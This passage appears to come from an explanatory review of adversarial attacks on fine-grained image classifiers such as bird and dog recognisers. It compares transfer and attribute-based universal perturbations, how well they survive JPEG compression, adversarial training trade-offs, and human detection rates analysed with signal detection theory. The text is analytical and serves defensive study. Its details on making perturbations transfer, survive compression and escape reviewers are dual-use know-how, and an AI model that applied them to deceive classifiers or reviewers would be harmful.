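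These figures may overstate how well the attacks would work on a newer classifier. Nakka and Alahi point out that all three bird classifiers belong to the same family of networks. On ImageNet, a single try with their method changed the label of 84.0% of images on average for older convolutional networks, but only 25.0% for newer transformers. Even after 40 tries, it changed the label of only 53.5% of images for transformers.

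Both of these bird tests were untargeted. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends transfer to chosen labels, using generators trained only on ImageNet to attack bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Attackers may not need much detail about the photographs. Qin and colleagues found that their perturbations for unknown datasets looked like nearly the same texture on every image and consisted mainly of three sine waves, one per colour channel. Optimising only these waves worked about as well.

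### Perturbations built from a bird's attributes

A universal perturbation is one pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph without recalculating it. A single pattern can't make much use of the small differences between species. *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models* (Shafiee and Elhamifar, 2022) presents a universal attack designed around those differences.

The bird collection comes with a description of each species in terms of 312 attributes, such as a red bill or a spotted belly. Shafiee and Elhamifar learned one pattern u for each attribute a, and built the perturbation for species c as a weighted sum:

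e_c = Σₐ ω_{c,a} · uₐ

The weights ω lie between −1 and 1 and come from a formula that compares the attribute with the species' description. A negative weight reverses the pattern. Training adjusts the patterns and the formula until some wrong species outscores the right one by a set margin. Because the weights depend only on the description, the attack also works for species with no training photographs. The attacker must either know the species or use the classifier's predicted label.

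They tested four classifiers that also use attributes to recognise species without training photographs. At an L2 norm of 6, which is about 4/255 per value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, the attack changed the label on 70% to 99% of photographs of species seen in training and 70% to 95% of photographs of unseen species. The ordinary universal perturbation changed the label on 26% to 51% and 24% to 46%, respectively. Under an L∞ limit of 0.06, about 15/255, the attack's advantage was smaller, and on one of the four classifiers a rival method that also uses a single pattern did slightly better. Perturbations learned on one classifier also worked well on the others, with a success rate above 90% in the best case.

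These rates cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed photographs was only 51% to 67% for species seen in training and 28% to 64% for the others (Shafiee and Elhamifar, supplement). A high success rate against them therefore doesn't show how often the perturbations would succeed against a classifier with 93% accuracy.

The wrong labels also covered only a fraction of the collection's 200 species. Perturbed photographs of familiar species received only 33 different labels, and those of unfamiliar species received 44. The classifier labelled many grey catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants "painted bunting", a small bird with a red breast. Attacks built from fine details can thus produce mistakes that a beginner would reject at once, and a reviewer who noticed a sudden run of painted buntings would have reason to investigate.

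### What saving the photograph does

A perturbation is computed as exact numbers, but people and classifiers usually receive a compressed file. JPEG compression splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) attributes the weakness of ordinary pixel attacks to this step, which easily filters out faint, fine-grained noise. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found that saving as JPEG often, but not always, reversed much of the damage from small gradient-sign perturbations and was not enough against larger ones.

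Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in their dog-breed study. At smaller budgets, the classifier labelled most of the perturbed photographs correctly again once they were saved as JPEG files, so the team chose a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget in tests of robust accuracy. They then kept only the images that the classifier still mislabelled in the form participants would see.

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested whether attacks that use only a classifier's confidence scores survive compression. They perturbed cat photographs until the classifier labelled them "dog", with a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), and then compressed them. They counted an image as surviving if the attack remained effective and lost less than 0.05 of its confidence.

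| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence | Median loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE (their own method) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.15 |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.50 |

Even at this large budget, few images passed the strict test. One reason may be that ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 50%, so a small drop in confidence can undo the attack. Panebianco and colleagues attribute the two better results to coarser perturbations, since ECLIPSE blurs its changes and Square Attack adds large squares. But SimBA-DCT also uses mainly coarse patterns and had the worst survival rate, so coarseness alone doesn't ensure that a perturbation survives.

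Attackers can design perturbations to withstand JPEG compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes perturbations that protect photographs of people from misuse by image generators. They sit mostly in the coarse and medium patterns, and their structure remained visible in the data after compression at JPEG quality 75 and 50. Perturbations that are not designed for compression also withstand light compression in some settings. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, and found that JPEG quality 90 weakened the attacks only a little. Heavier compression did not help, because it made the detectors worse.

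The type of compression also affects how much of the perturbation remains. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) studies face images compressed to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. With conventional formats, smaller files kept less of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 removed the most. Compression by trained neural networks left more of it, and file size hardly mattered. A bird app would store much larger files, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary uploads.

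There is less evidence on resizing. The 2026 work on feature synergy included scaling among its distortions, and every method it compared became less effective under distortion, but it targeted image generators. For birds and dogs, the most direct evidence on any kind of processing is still the dog-breed study's remark about JPEG.

The order of compression and perturbation also matters, since most photographs are already JPEG files when an attacker gets them. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50, a general classifier. PGD cut its accuracy from 80.1% to 9.7% on the original images, and to 1.0% on images that were compressed before the attack. Compression alone reduced accuracy to 66.3%, so part of the difference comes from the damage to the images. If a website compresses the upload again, the perturbation also has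 to survive that second compression, whose settings the attacker doesn't control.

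## Why do fine-grained classifiers fail under such small changes, and does robust training help?

An ordinary bird classifier loses almost all of its accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel value by one step out of 255. This is probably partly because species look alike, but large images, many categories and few training photographs also matter. Training on perturbed images makes a classifier harder to fool, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs, by an amount that depends heavily on the training method.

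### Accuracy under attack on birds and on everyday objects

Redgrave and Czajka trained several networks without any defence and ran AutoAttack on them. Some classified the birds in CUB-200-2011, and others classified the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 32 by 32 pixel pictures of everyday things in 10 and 100 categories.

| Network and task | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
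| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DenseNet-121, 200 bird species | 76.9% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 14.4% | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.04% |

At 1/255, the ResNet-50 correctly labeled about nine of the 5,794 test photographs, while the ResNet-18 with ten categories kept 39% accuracy. Look-alike categories are one of several possible explanations for the difference.

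Image size is one reason fine-grained classifiers fail under such small changes. A bird photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so an attacker can make 49 times as many small changes. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.5 for the photograph and only 0.2 for the CIFAR picture. To reach 1.5 on CIFAR, the attacker would need a budget of 7/255, and both ResNet-18 networks had lost nearly all their accuracy at 4/255. The advantage of everyday objects therefore disappears at equal L2 norms.

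The number of categories matters too. With the same network, picture size and training schedule, accuracy at 1/255 is 39% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training pictures per category. The bird task has 200 categories with about 27 training photographs each, but its networks started from ImageNet training, while the CIFAR networks started from random parameters.

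Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, made a closer comparison by fine-tuning the same network, ResNet-152, on CUB-200-2011 and on 50 coarse animal classes. At a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, its accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on the birds and from 93.5% to 70.5% on the animals. The bird task still had four times as many categories and far fewer training pictures for each, about 27 compared with 444. The attack, a repeated version of the gradient-sign method, also looks weak, because it left the bird network with 31% accuracy at more than twice the budget that cut the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's networks to almost zero. These figures are more useful for comparing the two tasks than for estimating robust accuracy.

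### Similar scores, similar beaks and background water

The small gap between the scores of similar species is an obvious possible cause, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether two sparrows are easier to confuse than a cat and a truck. In the linear example, a small gap doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction.

In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann examined the networks' internal features. Before a network computes any scores, it converts each region of the photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the region. If the regions that distinguish two species have nearly the same feature vectors, an attacker needs to change those vectors only slightly to make the network mistake one species for the other.

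In one study, researchers perturbed four photographs of black-footed albatrosses with PGD and mapped the regions that most influenced the labels of two bird classifiers. One classifier, which uses attention maps to weight each region of the photograph for each species, labelled all four birds as Laysan albatrosses, a close relative. Its attention was highest on the beak for both species, and their beaks look much alike.

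The other classifier, ProtoPNet, compares regions of the photograph with prototypes, which are typical regions it has learned for each species. Its wrong labels varied. In one photograph a wing matched a beak prototype, and in two others the best match was a piece of background, such as water, that many species share. Nakka and Salzmann concluded that these networks are fragile because the distinguishing regions of different species are too close in feature space, and because they use regions that don't distinguish species.

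Four photographs can illustrate an explanation but not establish it. A better test is whether a network designed around the explanation resists attacks. Nakka and Salzmann added attention to ProtoPNet so that the background would count for less, and they added two terms to the training loss. For a region t with feature vector xₜ and attention aₜ, the terms are roughly:

clustering = Σₜ aₜ · min ‖xₜ − p‖², over the prototypes p of the correct species

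separation = −Σₜ aₜ · min ‖xₜ − p‖², over the prototypes p of all other species

Minimising the clustering term pulls each important region towards the nearest prototype of its own species, while minimising the separation term pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other species. The table shows results for a VGG-16 network on birds. Nakka and Salzmann did not train any of these versions on perturbed images.

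| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| With attention | 75.7% | 13.8% |
| With attention and separation | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| With attention and clustering | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| With attention, clustering and separation | 73.2% | 30.1% |

Attention alone raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 13.8%, which fits the idea that reliance on the background makes a network fragile. It is less clear that closeness between species is the main problem, because pushing look-alike species apart helped only in combination with the clustering term. Without that term, it brought robust accuracy back to zero.

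The 30.1% is also too high. When Nakka and Salzmann made perturbations on a separate VGG-16 network and transferred them, the same defended network's accuracy dropped to 15.4% at the same budget. An attacker with full access could use those perturbations too, so the robust accuracy can't be higher than 15.4%. Nakka and Salzmann write that transfer attacks did less damage than direct ones, which would be a sign that the gradients are reliable. This is true of the attacks transferred from their other substitute network, DenseNet-121, but not of those from VGG-16. PGD therefore probably missed many effective perturbations, a kind of failure that Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to address. Still, 15.4% is a real improvement on a network whose accuracy had fallen to zero.

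On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, the original ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 network had 2.2% accuracy at 2/255, the same as on birds. The redesigned version again did much better.

### Predicted attributes move further for birds

If similar species were simply close together, a small change in a bird's description should be enough to turn it into another species. Gulshad and colleagues tested a similar idea with a second classifier, which uses the network's features to predict attributes, such as a blue head or a red belly, and then picks the class whose description is closest to them. They computed perturbations to fool the ordinary classifier and ran both classifiers on the perturbed images.

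At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the ordinary classifier lost 50 percentage points of accuracy on birds and 23 on coarse animal classes. The attribute-based classifier lost about 20 points on each. Gulshad and colleagues suggest that bird species share so many attributes that many must change before the label does. This reasoning is hard to follow, since species that share most of their attributes differ in only a few. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations targeted the ordinary classifier.

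Gulshad and colleagues also measured how far the predicted attributes moved between the clean and the perturbed image, and compared this with the distance between the descriptions of the correct and the wrong class. The predictions moved less than the distance between the classes for coarse animals, while the two distances largely overlapped for birds. They conclude that predicted attributes have to change significantly for a bird to be misclassified, but only slightly for a coarse category.

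This complicates the simple explanation, but there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. Descriptions of bird species are already closer together, so a movement of the same size covers more of the distance between them. The attack also keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the measured movement may be larger than was needed to change the label.

Their examples don't all involve look-alikes either. In one, the network classified a painted bunting as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head. In another, it classified a red-winged blackbird as a red-faced cormorant. Gulshad and colleagues then used an object detector to find the predicted attributes in the photographs. On perturbed images, it could find only those shared by the correct and wrong classes, because the photographs still showed the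 original birds.

### Adversarial training and its price on birds

Adversarial training puts perturbed images into the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and x and y for a training image and its correct label. The inner problem is the attacker's: find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is the trainer's: find the parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In practice, training alternates between the two:

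1. Take a small batch of training photographs.
2. Run PGD on each photograph against the current network.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed photographs.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation. With Redgrave and Czajka's 32 steps per photograph, each update took about 33 passes through the network instead of one.

It also cost a lot of accuracy. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy on birds fell from 73.7% to 34.6%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255, the budget used in training, was only 4.6%. Redgrave and Czajka explain the loss by features that predict the label well but that a perturbation can easily disrupt. If the training attack can always erase the trace of a faint wing bar, the network learns to ignore wing bars. They compared several methods that try to reduce the cost:

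- TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for changes in the network's output when the image is perturbed.
- Friendly adversarial training replaces the most damaging perturbation with the mildest one that still produces a wrong label.
- PART allows smaller perturbations in regions that matter little to the network's decision.
- Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training (SIP-AT), their own method, allows no perturbation at all in regions marked as meaningful.

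SIP-AT sets the perturbation to zero at marked pixel values and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, but only during training. For the human version, Redgrave and Czajka marked the pixel values using outlines of the bird that people had drawn for the dataset. The automatic version marks the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for at least half the total size of the gradient in a separate, adversarially trained network. In the tests, AutoAttack could change any part of the photograph.

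| ResNet-50 on birds | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| TRADES | 51.1% | 39.7% | 27.9% | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2% | 44.0% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| SIP-AT, human maps | 52.3% | 42.7% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
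| SIP-AT, automatic maps | 57.2% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

Redgrave and Czajka stress that SIP-AT had the highest clean accuracy among the defended networks. On birds, this is true only when SIP-AT uses automatic maps. Friendly adversarial training beat SIP-AT with human maps on every measure, and did so again on DenseNet-121. There it reached 60.7% clean accuracy and 26.7% accuracy at 4/255, while SIP-AT with automatic maps reached 63.3% and 16.7%.

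The two kinds of map probably give different results because they mark different regions. The automatic maps include parts of the background, such as a hummingbird feeder, which can help with clean photographs but doesn't reliably identify the species. Nakka and Salzmann attributed some of the successful attacks on albatrosses to the same kind of region. The human maps cover only the bird, so it is surprising that training with them worked at all, because that training perturbed only the background. Perhaps robustness carries over to the bird because the network applies many of the same filters to every part of the picture.

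### How much of the price comes from the training recipe

Standard adversarial training used the strongest perturbations but did worse than friendly adversarial training even at 8/255, which suggests that the network hadn't learned the birds properly in the first place. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using images of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and Caltech-256 (general objects). They took six networks that had been trained in the ordinary way on large collections and fine-tuned them for 50 epochs, or passes through the training photographs.

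When Ngnawé and colleagues used the full perturbation budget from the first epoch, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. At 4/255, learning began at about epoch 10 for general objects, epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft. The longer the delay, the more clean accuracy the network lost. They therefore used no perturbations for the first 12 epochs, raised the budget steadily until epoch 37, and then kept it at the full level.

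For a ResNet-50 on birds with a budget of 8/255, this schedule raised clean accuracy from 30.9% to 59.5% but changed robust accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The 30.9% is close to the 34.6% that Redgrave and Czajka measured after standard adversarial training. If ordinary training would give about 74% in both studies, the schedule cuts the loss in clean accuracy from around 40 points to around 15. Most of the loss in the earlier table may therefore come from how the network was trained.

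The schedule sometimes lowers robust accuracy. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it lowered robust accuracy on dogs at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3%, while raising clean accuracy from 68.9% to 78.4%. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for scheduled training, with each network trained and tested at the same budget.

| Collection | ConvNeXt, 4/255 | ConvNeXt, 8/255 | CLIP ConvNeXt, 4/255 | CLIP ConvNeXt, 8/255 |
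|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 85.2% / 45.0% | 80.7% / 24.3% | 79.1% / 42.1% | 73.6% / 22.8% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 78.4% / 26.3% | 68.9% / 9.8% | 70.9% / 25.9% | 62.7% / 11.4% |
| Cars (196 models) | 88.9% / 57.7% | 85.6% / 35.9% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 90.0% / 55.2% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 78.4% / 38.0% | 75.0% / 28.8% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 79.2% / 34.5% |
| General objects (257 categories) | 89.4% / 61.5% | 85.0% / 41.8% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 76.5% / 37.2% |

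This is a fairer test of how fine-grained categories affect robustness than the comparison with CIFAR, because the network and training method are the same in each column. Robustness is much lower on birds and dogs than on general objects, even though the general collection has more categories. However, the CLIP version of ConvNeXt was more robust on cars than on general objects. Cars of one model vary less than dogs of one breed, so variation within a category may matter as much as similarity between categories. This is only a plausible explanation, because the collections also differ in the number of training pictures.

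CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did very badly without the schedule. At 4/255, CLIP ConvNeXt reached 28.9% clean accuracy on birds with the full budget from the start and 79.1% with the schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues used only the image part of each CLIP model and trained a new classifier on top, so the results don't show how robust a model such as BioCLIP 2 is when it compares a photograph with species names directly.

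All these robust accuracies come from 10 steps of the PGD variant that AutoAttack also uses. The full battery would probably give lower numbers.

### The best robust models on general photographs

Progress on ImageNet has been much greater. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The best robust model for ImageNet, from 2024, had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. The 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary versions of the same networks. On CIFAR images at 8/255, where the comparison used exactly the same network, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points with 10 categories and 14.0 points with 100. Robust training thus seems to reduce clean accuracy more when there are more categories, at least when each category also has fewer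 training images.

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the number of categories alone can't explain why bird classifiers do so much worse. It also has about 1,300 pictures per category, far more than CUB-200-2011. Network size probably matters too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet models. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% for ResNet-101 (44.5 million parameters) to 62.3% for Swin-L (196.5 million). Swin-L was also trained for longer, so size doesn't explain the whole difference.

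Fine-tuning an already robust network can carry some of this progress over to fine-grained tasks. On aircraft at 4/255, Ngnawé and colleagues reached 62.0% robust accuracy with a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned at the full budget throughout, compared with 38.0% with an ordinary ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the schedule. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.3% and 78.4%.

Robustness also carries over between bird species. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, trained a network adversarially on 100 species and froze its feature-extracting layers. To add a new species, they averaged the features of a few clean photographs with those of the two most similar species from the first 100. A photograph gets the label of the species with the nearest average. When the network chose among five new species, with five photographs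 of each, clean accuracy was 71.5% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.3%. With one photograph of each, these fell to 56.4% and 32.2%. Random guessing would score 20%. These figures are not comparable with those above, because choosing among five species is far easier than choosing among 200. They do show that a survey could add a rare species without repeating the adversarial training.

### What a robust classifier changes for a reviewer

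A robust accuracy of about 5% at 8/255 sounds like failure, but robust training makes much more difference at smaller budgets. Redgrave and Czajka's results show what share of the ResNet-50's correct labels an attacker could change at each budget:

| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 17% | 34% | 61% | 89% |

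With ordinary training, an attacker can succeed almost every time using the smallest possible change. With friendly adversarial training, the same attacker needs a perturbation of about 4/255 to change most labels, and Redgrave and Czajka's survey found that people notice changes of that size much more often. Robust training therefore helps a reviewer even when it doesn't stop the attack, because it pushes the attacker towards changes that someone might see.

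Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure that averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, weighting them equally. By this measure, their schedule raised a ResNet-50's score on birds from 17.8% to 30.0% at a target of 8/255. An attacker who expects a person to check the images would prefer smaller budgets, so a measure for that situation should give those budgets more weight.

Robust training also leaves the reviewer with more natural errors. On 10,000 bird photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 would make about 2,630 natural errors. If an attacker perturbed ten photographs it would otherwise have labelled correctly, with a budget of 1/255, all ten attacks would succeed. With friendly adversarial training, it would make about 4,680 natural errors, and about two of the ten attacks would succeed. Stopping about eight attacks therefore adds about 2,050 wrong labels. Better training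 improves this trade-off. The scheduled ConvNeXt would make about 1,480 natural errors, compared with 690 for the best specialised bird classifier, and about half the attacks on its correct labels would fail even at 4/255.

When attackers must craft perturbations on a substitute model, the benefit of adversarial training also depends on how closely that model resembles the classifier under attack. Nakka and Salzmann transferred perturbations of 8/255 from a DenseNet-121 to a VGG-16 bird classifier with attention. The accuracy of the ordinarily trained classifier fell from 78.0% to 60.4%, while that of the adversarially trained one fell only from 54.9% to 54.0%. The ordinary classifier still labelled more of the perturbed photographs correctly. However, perturbations from a separate VGG-16 left it with 9.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for the adversarially trained classifier.

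## Can people tell that a bird photograph has been perturbed?

In a survey by Redgrave and Czajka, participants missed nearly all perturbations of 1/255 in bird photographs, noticed most at 4/255 and noticed over 80% at 8/255. This survey is the most direct evidence about perturbed photographs of look-alike categories. Participants were warned, shown examples and given no other task, so an ordinary reviewer would probably notice less.

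### The survey of 330 people

Redgrave and Czajka took five photographs of each of the 200 species in the CUB-200-2011 test set. They perturbed these 1,000 photographs by attacking either a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121 bird classifier. They recruited 330 paid participants through the website Prolific and gave each person images from one of the two attacks.

Participants first saw a clean image and one perturbed at 8/255, and learned that they would decide whether each image in a series was perturbed. They then saw another clean image and one perturbed at 1/255, to show them that the difference could be hard to see. Each person then judged 50 images, made up of ten photographs in five versions (clean, or perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255). If everyone finished, they made 16,500 judgments, or 3,300 for each version.

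Redgrave and Czajka write that people "almost always missed" the smallest perturbations, detected those of 4/255 and above most of the time, and detected over 80% at 8/255. A chart shows the rate for each version, including how often people called a clean image perturbed, but the text doesn't give that false alarm rate. This omission is a bigger problem than chance, which probably shifts each rate by no more than a few percentage points, given 3,300 judgments per version.

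The paper also doesn't say which attack produced the survey images, or whether the attacked classifiers had ordinary or adversarial training, and both could affect what people saw. Redgrave and Czajka cite earlier findings that adversarially trained networks give more interpretable maps of the pixels that influence their output. Perturbations computed on such a network might therefore follow the shape of the bird and look less like random speckle.

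### Why the detection rate needs a false alarm rate

Suppose two reviewers both flag 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255, but one flags 5% of clean images and the other flags 80%. The first reviewer can see the perturbation, while the second flags most images whether or not they are perturbed.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the ability to see a difference from the readiness to report one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the reasoning, which can be applied to bird photographs. Each photograph looks odd to the viewer to some degree. Clean and perturbed images both vary in how odd they look, forming two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for perturbed images centred higher. The viewer answers "perturbed" whenever the oddness exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion.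 A viewer who lowers the criterion catches more perturbed images but also flags more clean ones.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. If the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 20%, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. With the same detection rate and a false alarm rate of 50%, d′ is 0.84. The last column of the table converts d′ into how often the viewer would pick the perturbed image from a pair with one clean and one perturbed image.

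| False alarm rate, with 80% detection | d′ | Correct choices between a clean and a perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 96% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 93% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 72% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |

Redgrave and Czajka's other results put a rough limit on the false alarm rate. A perturbation of 1/255 is unlikely to make a photograph look cleaner, so people probably flagged clean images no more often than images perturbed at 1/255. If "almost always missed" means that they flagged about 10% of the images at 1/255, the false alarm rate was at most 10%, and d′ at 8/255 was at least 2.1. But elsewhere the paper reports only that people performed poorly on small perturbations. If they flagged 40% of the images at 1/255, the false alarm rate could have been nearly as high, and d′ at 8/255 as low as 1.1. Either way, the participants flagged far more images at 8/255 than at 1/255,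 so they were not just answering "perturbed" to everything.

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers, the only kind the bird survey collected, aren't enough to test this assumption. Researchers would also have to ask people how confident they were in each answer.

### How the design affects the result

Four in five images in the survey were perturbed. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) recommends that such studies show both kinds of image equally often and tell participants so, because people adjust their answers to what they expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, with tasks ranging from finding a letter to screening luggage.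 People were much less willing to report a target when 1% to 30% of trials contained one than when 40% to 60% did, but their sensitivity (d′) hardly differed. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* also included a condition in which targets were common, and found the same pattern, with a large shift in willingness to report a target (the criterion) and a very small one in sensitivity.

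The high share of perturbed images therefore probably raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, without changing d′ much. It is hard to tell how strong this effect was. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people received feedback after every trial, and Redgrave and Czajka don't mention giving any. Half of the perturbed images also had budgets of only 1/255 or 2/255. Most of these probably looked clean, so it may have seemed to participants that about 40% of the images were perturbed, not 80%. Untrained people may even react the other way. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported fractures more readily when fractures were common, but novices reported them more readily when they were rare.

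Showing each photograph more than once also made the task easier. Someone who has already seen the clean version of a warbler can notice that a later version is grainier, but a reviewer normally sees only one version. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), the average detection rate across many kinds of attack was 75.9% when people compared two images side by side, and 62.2% in a later experiment with single images. The bird survey probably falls between the two, since participants had to remember the earlier version. Repetition improves people's ability to tell the images apart, so it raises d′ as well as the detection rate. At the smallest budgets, repetition might have had the opposite effect, because a photograph perturbed at 1/255 may look clean to someone who has just seen it at 8/255. The bird survey's paper doesn't give the order in which the versions appeared.

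The warning also raised detection. A user who uploads a photograph of a sparrow has no reason to look for speckle in the sky behind it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, studied how often people overlook things they don't expect. In their first experiment, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and 28.6% of them said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to guess whether the line had been on the left or the right, 63.6% guessed correctly, so some had seen more than they reported.

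In another of their experiments, some participants were shown no extra shape but were still asked whether they had noticed anything. About 7% of them said yes, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. This gives a d′ of about 2.0, with a criterion that leans towards "no". Unwarned reviewers of bird photographs may likewise overlook a strange texture, or half-notice it and not mention it. The percentages don't apply to reviewers, who can look at a photograph for as long as they like.

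The second example in the instructions may have raised the false alarm rate. After learning that a perturbed image can look almost exactly like a clean one, a cautious participant might flag a clean photograph.

Participants were not asked to name the bird, so they could look only at texture. A reviewer comparing bill shapes and wing bars would probably notice fewer perturbations. The survey results also don't show whether any participant saw a different species or would have accepted the classifier's wrong label.

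The warning, the repetition and the narrow task all make the survey's detection rates higher than you would expect from untrained people in ordinary use. The rates may also depend on the attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), where half the images were perturbed, people flagged only 27.4% of those perturbed at 8/255, although they knew to look for perturbations.

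### When few images are perturbed

The survey measured how often people flag a perturbed image. A reviewer needs to know the reverse, which is how likely a flagged image is to be perturbed. This depends on how common perturbed images are. If π is the share of perturbed images, H the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of flagged images that are perturbed = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

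If 100 of 100,000 uploaded photographs are perturbed, a reviewer who detects 80% of perturbed photographs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones will flag 80 perturbed photographs and 9,990 clean ones. Only 0.8% of the flagged photographs are perturbed. Detecting all 100 would raise this to only 1.0% at the same false alarm rate.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with detection fixed at 80%. The first row uses the survey's mix of images, so it shows how reliable a flag would look in a study like this one.

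| Share of images perturbed | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 5 | 99.7% | 97% | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 47% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

People tend to ignore the first column when they judge how much a warning means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examined the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its hypothetical network produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. For most alarms to be real, the false alarm rate had to be around 1 in 100,000, and improving the detection rate made little difference. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

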